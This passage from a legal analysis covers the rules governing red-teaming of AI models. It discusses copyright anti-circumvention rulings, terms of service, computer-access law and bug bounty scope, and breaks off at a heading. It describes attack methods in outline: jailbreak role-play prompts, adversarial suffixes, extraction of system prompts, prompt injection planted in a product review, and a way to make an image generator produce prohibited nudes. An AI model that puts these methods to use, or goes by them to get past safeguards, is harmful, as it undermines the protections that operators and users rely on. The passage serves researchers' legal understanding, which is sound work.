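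Perlmutter thought copyright probably protects at least some of the ordinary programs around the model, such as the chat window and the filters. But as of October 2024, she wrote, it had not been "conclusively determined" whether generative AI models themselves can be copyrighted. One reason for doubt is that copyright protects what human authors create, while an automated training process produces a model's weights.

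Even if a model is copyrightable, a customer may never get access to it in the sense relevant to copyright law. Perlmutter noted that the software around the model can act "like a proxy" between the model and the user. The customer receives text but never the weights. The disc licensors, who opposed the exemption, similarly argued that a user who gets past a safety guardrail gains no additional access to the underlying work.

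Perlmutter called the evidence on whether customers access the model thin and left the question open, since her other reasons were enough. If a court agrees that customers don't access the model, the vendor will have a hard time using Section 1201 against anything people type into a chat window. The vendor would have to show that the researcher had broken into some other program.

She also considered whether the research would infringe copyright in the ordinary sense, for example by copying part of a program. She wasn't sure a copyright owner would have a basic case. If one did, she thought all four factors that US courts weigh in deciding fair use would favor the researchers, because they publish findings about a system's flaws, the code they study is functional, they copy little or none of it, and their papers don't compete with the product. This was the researchers' strongest argument,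 but it couldn't get them an exemption because she thought the law they wanted to be exempt from didn't apply to them.

### New accounts, rate limits and guardrails

Perlmutter then examined the supporters' three examples of locks.

An account login is an access control under Section 1201 because a user has to supply a password or key to get in, and a researcher who hacked past it could violate the law. But the supporters had described researchers who, after their accounts were suspended, opened new ones with another credit card and phone number or borrowed a colleague's account. These researchers were still using valid credentials, so the login worked as designed.

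Most federal trial courts that have considered the matter agree that using a valid password without permission isn't circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, a 2004 New York case, the court rejected a claim against a company that had entered a password the plaintiff itself had generated. The company may have had no right to use the password, but it hadn't bypassed the password check. Perlmutter added in a footnote that she was not endorsing such conduct. A host can still ban the researcher's accounts under its terms, and computer access laws may apply.

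A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. Perlmutter didn't think this fit the definition of a lock, because Section 1201 covers measures that require users to supply something to get in, and a rate limit makes them wait before sending more requests.

Supporters said that researchers get around rate limits by having their software wait longer after each error message. Perlmutter saw this as closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it, and noted that OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. Researchers can also switch between internet addresses, so that their requests seem to come from different places. She found little evidence about this method but cited *CouponCabin v. Savings.com*, a 2016 case in Indiana in which a website had blocked all traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court held that the block didn't effectively control access,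 because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

Guardrails are the most important example for red-teaming. Perlmutter discussed filters, system prompts and safety training separately, and concluded that none of them effectively controls access to a work. A user doesn't need a password or other special information to satisfy them, and an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts gets through. They also let through much of what they are supposed to stop. In one study the supporters cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though nobody was trying to trick them.

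Perlmutter doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent guardrails, even if they counted as locks. Such a prompt might ask a forbidden question about malware as part of a role-play. The user is defeating the guardrail's purpose, but the system processes the prompt like any other, and the guardrail still works afterwards. The closest thing to traditional circumvention in the evidence was the adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Perlmutter thought that even this might not impair the model's safety training any more than clever wording does.

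The academic researchers had also mentioned fine-tuning. She answered that safety training is unlikely to be an effective lock if harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

Her description of guardrails suggests an answer for most of the researcher's plans. To ask the assistant for dangerous advice about bleach, or for the same refund under different names, the researcher only types messages into a chat window while logged in to her own account. The answer is less certain for planting an instruction in a product review, because the supporters had described only jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning. But the model processes the review like any other text, so the same reasoning probably applies.

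### Whether the ban had stopped any research

The supporters also had to show causation, meaning that without Section 1201 they could lawfully access the software they needed, and Perlmutter found that they had not shown this.

One of their main pieces of evidence was *Masterkey*, a 2024 study of jailbreak prompts by Gelei Deng and colleagues. The team left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiments, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. Perlmutter considered this some evidence that account rules hamper research. But the team never wrote that Section 1201 or fear of the law had stopped it from circumventing those rules. It had also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

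The supporters also cited a 2024 article by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen about Midjourney, an image generator that produced near-copies of film scenes. Midjourney banned Southen after he published early results. He opened two more accounts and lost both, along with the subscription fees, but finished the project. Midjourney also added a general warning about legal action to its terms. Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened Southen with a Section 1201 claim, and she thought opening new accounts wouldn't have supported one.

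She thought the underlying problem was the hosting company's control over its service. With or without Section 1201, the company can close accounts, change the model in the middle of a study or refuse to reveal which model it is using. She quoted the researchers' own paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which conceded that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions.

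The remaining claim was that fear of Section 1201 deterred research. Perlmutter wanted a concrete example of research that the law had deterred, and the supporters gave none. She didn't insist on lawsuits or threatening letters, but her standard was still demanding because people seldom publish accounts of studies they decided not to do. NTIA accepted the academics' general statements about their fears. It also argued that the copyright problem still matters despite account rules, because breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201.

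Another reason Perlmutter refused was that a formal exemption for some kinds of AI testing might lead people to conclude that all other testing violates Section 1201, when it probably doesn't.

### NTIA's exception for hidden system prompts

NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and rate limits, but they disagreed about researchers using a jailbreak prompt to make a model reveal its system prompt. The vendor has trained the model not to disclose this text in ordinary use, and NTIA considers extracting it anyway to be circumvention of a technological measure.

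The argument that extracting a system prompt counts as circumvention is stronger than the same argument about most jailbreaks. When a jailbroken model gives dangerous advice about bleach, it writes a new answer, and it is hard to say which copyrighted work the user has unlocked. A system prompt is a particular text that someone wrote and chose to hide. Perlmutter's observation that countless ordinary prompts get past guardrails also carries less weight here, because ordinary prompts do not normally produce the system prompt.

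But the statute's definition is a problem for NTIA too, because it requires a lock to let people in when they supply the right information with the owner's authority. The shop's assistant refuses everyone and has no password that would let authorized customers see its instructions. A system prompt of a few plain sentences may also contain too little original expression for copyright to protect. Perlmutter didn't address these points and replied only that jailbreak prompts, as the supporters had described them, were unlikely to involve circumvention.

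The disagreement matters to the researcher at the shop, who might want to see the system prompt to find out why the assistant gives bad advice. If NTIA is right, she needs permission from whoever wrote the prompt, which may be the shop rather than the vendor.

NTIA also asked the Office to say explicitly if it believed that the researchers' methods fell outside Section 1201, because it thought that uncertainty about the law was itself a burden on research. Perlmutter largely did this. NTIA's other request was that, if she refused a new exemption, she interpret the existing one for security research to cover at least some AI research, on the theory that biased or infringing output can itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined. The rules require a petition to expand an exemption, nobody had filed one for the security exemption, and she wasn't sure that the evidence would have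 justified expanding it. A broader exemption also wouldn't have helped much, because researchers would still have needed a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorization.

### What the denial is worth to a researcher

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the final rule of October 2024 followed Perlmutter's recommendation to refuse the exemption. Her reasoning was still mostly good news for researchers, since it came from the official whose job is to advise on Section 1201. She also called the research valuable and stressed that refusing an exemption was not a judgment on its merits.

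Perlmutter's recommendation is not a court ruling, so a vendor could still sue, and a judge could read the statute differently. The trial-court decisions she relied on don't bind other courts, and some concern passwords or blocked internet addresses, which are only loosely similar to a model's refusals. She also limited her conclusions to the evidence before her and used words such as "unlikely" and "does not appear". The researcher's lawyer could cite the recommendation as a careful official reading of the law, but it doesn't give the researcher immunity.

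Stealing an API key or breaking through a login may well violate Section 1201, even if the researcher does it to find and report a flaw.

### The 2027 rulemaking

The Office has since begun its next three-year review. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), it published a notice on October 28, 2026 that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The security exemption is therefore on course for renewal. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, confirms that the notice names the security exemption. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

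Under the U.S. Copyright Office's rules, a petition to renew the security exemption can ask only for the existing wording, so the condition about a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorization will stay. Anyone who wants the exemption to cover bias or other harmful output has to petition for that separately.

The Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, by Gayed's count, and sorted the proposals into ten classes. It is not clear whether any of the classes concerns AI research. Gayed lists captioning, disc playback, software on smart televisions, two classes for video games and a broad class for repair, which leaves four unnamed. The Office's summary page names only the repair class. The one passage about AI that Gayed quotes from the notice concerns academic researchers at nonprofit institutions who circumvent locks to collect training data, and doesn't cover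 testing another company's model.

The deadline for petitions was August 24, 2026. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, supporters of an exemption will normally have to wait for the next review. If one does, they must submit their full legal arguments and evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. The Office does not accept new evidence in the replies or at the spring hearings, so the concrete examples that Perlmutter found missing in 2024 would have to be in the first round of comments.

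## What the host can forbid through its terms and computer-access law

Copyright law probably doesn't stop the researcher from typing what she likes into the shop's chat window, but the shop can set rules in its contract with her, close her account, or sue her under laws against unauthorized access to computers. If she sends ordinary prompts from her own account, by far the most likely result is that she loses it. Computer-access law becomes a serious risk if she reaches other people's data or comes back after the shop has told her to stay away.

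### What a breach of the terms can cost

Suppose the shop's terms allow customers to use the assistant only for shopping and forbid false names. When the researcher asks for the same refund under six names, she breaks both rules. The shop can sue her for the breach, though it isn't a crime in itself. A court would normally award the shop what the breach cost, which for a few dozen messages is the price of running the model and perhaps some staff time. Keeping the refunds would be much more serious, because taking money under a false name can be fraud whatever the terms say.

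The sums can be larger when a company breaks another company's terms as part of its business. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis of recent cases, describes the case of hiQ Labs, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting public data wasn't unauthorized access to a computer. But a lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. One researcher would be unlikely to owe that much, but she could still be liable for breach of contract even if a court found that she hadn't broken computer-access law.

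AI companies' terms forbid much of what red-teamers do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar methods. Many of these companies also expressed support for independent research, without saying when it would be allowed. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A researcher testing whether the image generator copies film scenes could reasonably wonder whether this applied to her.

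### Which of the vendor's rules reach a customer

The researcher has never agreed to the vendor's terms, and a contract normally binds only the people who made it. The vendor can still impose its rules on her through the shop.

Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to produce harmful output without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's 2025 agreement for business customers makes the customer responsible for its end users and bars it from letting them break OpenAI's policies. A shop that signs such an agreement will probably copy the main prohibitions into its own terms. The researcher is then bound by the shop's version, and normally only the shop can enforce it. The vendor could sue her for breach only if she had accepted its terms directly, or if the shop's terms gave the vendor a right to enforce them.

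But the vendor has strong leverage over the shop. The researcher's prompts arrive under the shop's account, so if they violate the vendor's policy, the shop appears to be misusing the model. The vendor can warn the shop or cut off its access, and the shop's easiest response is to ban the researcher. It may do this even if it would have welcomed her findings.

Some restrictions, such as Together AI's ban on competitive benchmarking, normally bind only the shop. A shop that buys a model through a cloud company's catalog may have to accept both the cloud company's terms and the vendor's, and neither company can waive the other's terms.

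### Security testing on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds

As of 2025, Amazon Web Services let customers run penetration tests (attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) on a list of its services without asking first. Microsoft and Google didn't require advance approval either. All three cloud companies restricted tests that could disrupt the service, such as flooding a server with traffic, and Microsoft and Google expressly told customers to keep their tests away from other customers' systems.

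These permissions belong to the cloud customer, here the shop, and don't give an outsider any right to test the shop's systems. The shop can hire the researcher or authorize her to test on its behalf. She then works within the shop's permission and must follow the cloud company's rules.

Even then, the permission may not cover what she wants to do. Penetration-testing rules mainly concern servers, networks and applications, while the vendor's usage policy governs attempts to make the model produce harmful output. A shop that is allowed to attack its own login page may not be allowed to jailbreak the model behind the chat window. The shop has to read both sets of rules even when the same company wrote them, as can happen with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also sell their own models.

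### Two researchers who lost their accounts

A host can easily close an account without going to court. It usually doesn't need to prove a breach either, since terms of service commonly let a company end an account at its own discretion.

Tim Boucher describes one such ban in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, a statement he wrote for the US Copyright Office. Boucher, who works on online trust and safety, had found a way to make an unnamed image-generation service reliably produce nude images that its terms prohibited. He asked for something permitted and close in meaning, such as a "beach party", and then requested variations of the result. He feared that people could use the flaw on uploaded photographs to make fake nudes of real individuals.

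The company had no bug bounty, no disclosure program and no private contact for such reports, so Boucher published his findings online. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote about it. The company then suspended Boucher's account without an explanation or a chance to appeal. A second journalist found that the flaw was still there.

Boucher had therefore made and published his discovery before he lost access, but he couldn't check whether the company ever fixed the flaw. He believed that opening a second account to check might violate Section 1201, and he became "extremely reluctant" to do similar work on any platform. The Copyright Office later concluded that opening a new account is not circumvention, so his fear of Section 1201 was probably misplaced. But his fear did stop a specific test, and Perlmutter said the supporters of an exemption had failed to provide evidence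 of this kind. Boucher expected the Hacking Policy Council to attach his statement to its submission.

When Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, he instead opened new accounts and finished his study. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, write that the suspensions came without warning or justification. They add that lost subscriptions can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it harder to open another account.

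Both accounts come from the researchers' side and omit the company's reasons. They suggest that a ban is more effective at preventing a retest than at suppressing the first finding. A ban from a shop could harm the researcher more, because her account may also hold her orders, warranties and store credit.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, as well as Midjourney, had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Colleagues also told them that some researchers chose less sensitive subjects or shared results only with close contacts. They acknowledged that these conversations were an imperfect sample because they left out people who had been put off the work entirely.

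### Broken terms and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act carries criminal penalties and also allows private lawsuits. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, a company bringing a typical civil claim has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or exceeded her authorized access, that she obtained information from it, and that the company lost at least $5,000 within a year. A few dozen prompts won't cost the shop $5,000 in computing, but the cost of investigating them can count toward the total.

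For years, courts disagreed about whether someone exceeds authorized access by using a computer for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a license plate for a man who had offered him money. His department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court ruled that his improper purpose did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access only by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases.

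The Court described this as asking whether a gate is up or down. The shop has opened the chat window to every customer with an account, so the researcher doesn't violate the Act merely by asking about bleach when the terms permit only questions about orders. But in a footnote the Court left open whether a contract can close a gate or only technology can. The shop would have a slightly better argument if its terms barred researchers from the assistant, instead of restricting what they may use it for.

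*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), an earlier case, is even closer to the refund study. Researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking a public website's terms in this way doesn't violate the Act's access provisions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but *Van Buren* tends to support it.

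The test with the planted product review needs more care. Both accounts belong to the researcher, so she is entitled to see the address that the assistant reveals. If the assistant revealed a stranger's address, she would have obtained data from an area closed to her, and that would be much easier to defend if the disclosure was accidental than if she had sought it.

It may also be unclear whether there was a gate. This could happen if the order-lookup tool can retrieve any customer's order, and the only barrier is a line in the system prompt telling the model, which doesn't always follow such instructions, to discuss the current customer's orders. The shop would say it had configured the assistant to keep customers' records separate, while the researcher would say the shop had never locked them. *Van Buren*, which concerned an ordinary database, doesn't settle this.

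### Coming back after a ban

Permission from an account holder may not be enough once the platform has refused. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered Power, a company whose website let people manage several social networks in one place. Users gave Power their Facebook login details, and Power used their accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

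The court held that Power could reasonably have thought at first that the users' consent was sufficient. After the letter, Power knew that Facebook had withdrawn permission, and its continued access violated the Act. The judges compared this to a friend lending you the key to a safe deposit box. If you bring a shotgun and the bank throws you out, your friend's permission doesn't let you back in. The judges also said that violating a website's terms isn't enough on its own for liability.

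This ruling is a problem for researchers who respond to a ban by opening new accounts or hiding their IP addresses. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen describes these steps as sometimes necessary to continue the work. Section 1201 probably doesn't forbid them, but once the host has clearly stated the ban in a letter, they could be unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

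An automated suspension is more ambiguous. A message that an account has been closed for "unusual activity" may mean that the company objects to the person, or only to what the account did. Someone in Boucher's position, who received no explanation, has a better argument for opening another account than someone who received a letter forbidding any further use of the service. Opening one is still risky, especially if she disguises her identity.

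### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important recent case on permission from users is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can find and buy products for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon said that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

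In March 2026 a trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures*. The two cases looked much alike because Amazon's customers had agreed to let the assistant in and Amazon had refused.

On August 4, 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because of how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's own computer. When the customer gives the assistant a task, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to click. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook.

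The panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime merely to use an AI browser. It applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason as the federal one. The state law may define access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but the provision Amazon used still applies only to the person who causes the access.

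In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Kieran McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision and stressed that it is narrow. The court expressly declined to create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked what this means for users, since Amazon might try to sue the customer if the customer is the one accessing Amazon.

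That question matters to the researcher because she is the user. If she runs a program on her laptop that sends 500 prompts to the shop's assistant, then under this reasoning she, not the program's author, is accessing the shop's computers. The ruling protects the toolmaker but doesn't decide whether her own access is authorized, although the court's concern about criminalizing ordinary users would help her. If a testing company's servers contacted the shop directly, that company might be the one accessing it, as Power was, and might have to answer for the test.

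MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest request to block Perplexity, leaving the August ruling in place. Later that month Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". After losing its court order, Amazon could still refuse the traffic and cite its contract with the shopper.

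### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

Federal prosecutors follow stricter limits than the Act itself imposes. The Department of Justice sets out the policy it adopted in May 2022 in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of its manual for prosecutors. Under that policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. They must also consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act.

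Two other parts of the policy may help an AI researcher more. The department won't bring a case for exceeding authorized access merely because someone broke the terms of a service open to the public. Its examples include using pseudonyms on a social network that forbids them and creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. This protection isn't limited to security researchers, so it should cover the refund study, whose requests under invented names in a chat window open to customers resemble these examples.

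Under the policy, prosecutors also won't charge access "without authorization" if anyone with the power to authorize the access had done so. If the shop permits a researcher to test its assistant, the researcher shouldn't face a federal charge for using the shop's site just because the vendor didn't agree. The shop's permission would count for less if the researcher also entered the vendor's own servers.

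The protection's limits closely follow the court cases. Someone who may access only her own account but enters another person's can face charges. The department treats authorization as withdrawn once the person receives and understands an unambiguous letter telling her to stop. For a charge of exceeding authorized access, the policy requires a division made through "computer code or configuration", but the division doesn't have to be effective. A prosecutor could argue that a system prompt separating customers' orders is configuration, even if a clever message gets past it.

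By its own terms, the policy creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court, and the department can change it. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or private companies. Harley Geiger noted in README's *How far can ‘good-faith’ hacking go* that organizations can still bring civil suits under the Act and that researchers may violate state laws.

The policy still did not mention AI in May 2026, when the manual's text was marked as last updated in May 2022. Security research on an AI system can qualify, because an AI system runs on a computer. But the policy uses the older definition of good-faith research, which includes the word "solely", so it is a poor fit for a project that looks for both leaked addresses and unequal refunds.

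In April 2024, HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* asked the Department of Justice to fill this gap by protecting good-faith AI red-teaming and "trustworthiness testing". Later that year Nicole Argentieri, a senior official in the Criminal Division, announced that the department would update its Vulnerability Disclosure Framework to account for good-faith security research into AI systems. The framework advises organizations that want to receive reports of flaws, so updating it wouldn't change which cases prosecutors may bring. According to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*, Argentieri also said that the department believed good-faith research could coexist with the laws it enforces, and that much about AI was "still unsettled".

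### The United Kingdom and the European Union

A researcher in London has less protection. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to make a computer perform any function in order to access a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. Prosecutors don't have to show a financial loss or a broken security measure. Sending a prompt makes the shop's computer perform a function, so the case would depend on whether the shop had consented to that kind of access and what the researcher knew.

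British courts have read that consent narrowly. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to open some customers' accounts didn't extend to others. That resembles the gates-up-or-down test in *Van Buren*, but the UK has no equivalent ruling that a forbidden purpose is irrelevant. Prosecutors are still unlikely to charge someone for typing an ordinary question into a public chat window, but a researcher who knows that the shop's terms prohibit testing is in a weaker position than she would be in California.

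In December 2025, the Act had no defense for good-faith research, but Dan Jarvis, the UK's security minister, said the government was looking at creating one for security researchers. Parliament may have acted since then, so anyone planning a test would need to check. A defense limited to security vulnerabilities would not cover the refund study, and the American policy's research exception probably doesn't either. British prosecutors, unlike American ones, have not publicly promised to ignore mere breaches of terms.

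The EU's rules are more favorable to someone who only breaks a contract. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally accesses a system without permission by infringing a security measure, except in minor cases. Its preamble says that violating a user policy or terms of service shouldn't be the sole basis for a prosecution. The directive sets only a minimum, so national laws can be stricter.

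Courts can also penalize people for getting past weak security. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found unencrypted in a company's software. The password opened a database containing other customers' records, and he had reported the flaw.

Belgium has protected good-faith security researchers since 2023, even if the owner of the system hasn't invited them, and Portugal adopted a similar rule in December 2025. Both countries require the researcher to do no more than necessary and to report the flaw promptly. Such laws remove criminal liability under stated conditions, but they don't oblige a shop to keep the researcher's account open. The shop's website, the cloud company's servers and the researcher may also be in three different countries, so she may not know which country's law applies until she finds out where the model is running.

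## Getting permission that covers both the vendor and the host

Before testing the shop's assistant, the researcher wants the vendor to promise not to bring a copyright claim and the shop to promise not to close her account or sue. Either company may agree, refuse or never reply, so she may get both promises, only the vendor's, only the shop's, or neither.

### Both companies agree

A tester with permission from both the vendor and the host can safely do only what both allow. Suppose the vendor lets her jailbreak its model, and the host, a shop, lets her test its login page and refund form. The shop hasn't agreed to a jailbreak that makes the assistant issue a refund, so she still has to ask the shop for permission to try one.

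Other parties can still bring claims. The cloud company may restrict testing on its servers, and neither the shop nor the vendor can consent for a customer whose address leaks. Longpre and colleagues point out that a company's promise not to sue protects researchers only from civil claims. In some places, making a model produce certain content, particularly images and video, can be a crime even for red-teaming.

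### Only the vendor agrees

The vendor's consent removes the risk of a Section 1201 claim over the vendor's software, but the shop can still ban her or sue for breach of its terms. She can use the vendor's own service to test whether the model gives dangerous advice about bleach when it has no manual or system prompt, but not to test what happens when someone plants an instruction in one of the shop's reviews.

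For that, she should ask the shop for a test account with invented orders and refunds that move no money. The account has to reach the assistant that customers use, with the same prompt and filters, or the results won't apply to it. The shop should agree more readily once the vendor has consented, because it no longer has to fear that the vendor will cut off its access over her prompts.

### Only the shop agrees

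The shop's consent probably protects her more than the vendor's would. It deals with the contract and most of the risk under computer-access law, as long as she stays within the shop's own systems. The vendor's copyright claim against someone who types prompts into a chat window is weak anyway.

The main danger is to the shop, because the vendor may treat her prompts as misuse by the shop. She can reduce this danger by avoiding jailbreaks, which neither test needs. The refund study uses only polite requests under different names, and a real customer could ask the bleach question. A planted review is prompt injection, which some vendors' policies restrict, so the shop should get the vendor's approval first. The shop is a paying customer, so it is more likely than a stranger to get an answer.

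### Neither agrees

If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, and the researcher knows which one, she can download the weights and test them on her own computer. She has no account to lose and costs the shop nothing. The model's license can still set limits, though. Longpre and colleagues note that Llama 2's license ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation. The downloaded weights also come without the shop's filters, documents and tools, so she would learn little about the refund form from testing them.

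On the shop's site, she can ask what an ordinary customer would ask and save the answers. That is enough to document bad advice about bleach, but not to measure how often it occurs.

Asking for permission can also leave her worse off. If the shop doesn't answer, its terms don't change. But if it tells her in writing not to test the assistant, the letter is evidence that she knew her testing was unwelcome.

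### What the vendors' bounty programs cover

A researcher may not need to negotiate if a company has already published an invitation. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports of flaws, while a vulnerability disclosure program accepts reports without paying, usually under similar rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid program, and 36% had no public way to report a flaw.

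These invitations normally cover only the company's own systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers systems that Anthropic owns, operates or controls. It excludes third parties' systems, even those under an Anthropic web address, and Anthropic tells researchers to follow the third party's own policy for them. In its early 2025 bounty rules, Google warned that partners operate some Google-branded sites and said, "We can't authorize you to test these systems on behalf of their owners".

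If the shop runs on Google's cloud, the rules are even more explicit. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, also in their early 2025 version, do not authorize tests of customers' applications. Customers can authorize those tests themselves, so the researcher has to ask the shop for permission.

In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) put all of its online services in scope for bug bounties by default, including new ones from the day of release. It also made more flaws in third-party code eligible for rewards when they affect Microsoft's services. This helps a researcher when Microsoft is the host and another company supplied the faulty part. In the shop's case, however, Microsoft would be the supplier and the faulty service would belong to someone else. A flaw in Microsoft's content filter might qualify, but the announcement doesn't permit the researcher to look for it through the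 shop's chat window.

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for safety problems in its products that don't count as security flaws. One eligible problem closely resembles the planted review, in that an attacker's text takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. The attack has to work at least half the time. The shop's assistant doesn't qualify, however, because the agent has to be an OpenAI product such as ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI also requires tests involving MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third party. Even with OpenAI's invitation, a researcher testing the shop's assistant would still be subject to the shop's rules.

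None of these four companies' invitations therefore authorizes a test of an assistant on another company's platform.

### Which flaws the programs accept

Most programs also leave out part of what an AI red-teamer looks for. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, all nine that mentioned access to data accepted reports about it. Of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaking, three accepted reports of it. Ten accepted reports of harmful or insecure output, and twelve did not. A report of a leaked address would therefore fit most programs that take AI reports, but reports of unequal refunds or bad advice about bleach often would not.

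Companies gave several reasons for rejecting jailbreak reports. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. Google's first reason is convincing for a chatbot that only produces text, but less so for the shop, where a customer who jailbreaks the assistant in her own session might get a refund she isn't owed.

Researchers need to read a policy's exclusions closely. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks by email, but its policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and its promise not to sue covers research done in accordance with the policy. A researcher who emails a jailbreak as asked is therefore not clearly protected for the testing that produced it. Piao and colleagues note that Anthropic has separately expanded its bug bounty to cover its safeguards, so the researcher should look for a current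 program that names jailbreaks.

OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public safety bounty but periodically runs private bounties on particular harms, such as biological risks. Google started a separate AI bounty in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the program covers harmful actions by the AI, theft of sensitive data and help with phishing, among other things.

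### Programs run by hosts

Some businesses invite tests of the AI on their own sites. Piao and colleagues count the travel sites Priceline and Skyscanner among the nine most supportive companies in their study. Skyscanner supplied an example query for testing its AI for bias, so it is an unusually good fit for something like the refund study. Tripadvisor, by contrast, declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and Skroutz, a Greek shopping site, did the same for "our AI-chatbot agent".

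The largest group, 44% of the companies, had a program or contact address but didn't mention AI. That doesn't necessarily mean they refuse to deal with AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed one that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code.

The study left out companies that only install a chatbot on their website, so it doesn't show how many ordinary shops have such programs. Piao and colleagues write that smaller companies using ready-made AI components don't seem to have adopted AI disclosure rules yet. They recommend that a business building on someone else's model either forward reports to the model's provider, or name the AI services it uses and direct researchers to the right policy. Either would help the researcher at the shop, who doesn't know the vendor's name.

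### Researcher access programs

Under an access program, a vendor approves a researcher or project in advance, and sometimes provides free use of the model or a closer look at how it works. This suits long studies better than a bounty does, because the researcher doesn't have to find a reportable flaw to justify the work. However, the program only gives access to the vendor's model, and the vendor's approval has no effect on the shop.

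Longpre and colleagues criticized how vendors chose participants. Some programs didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. These complaints came from informal discussions among red-teamers, so they are weak evidence of how often favoritism occurred. But a vendor that picks its own examiners has a conflict of interest even if it picks them honestly.

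### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

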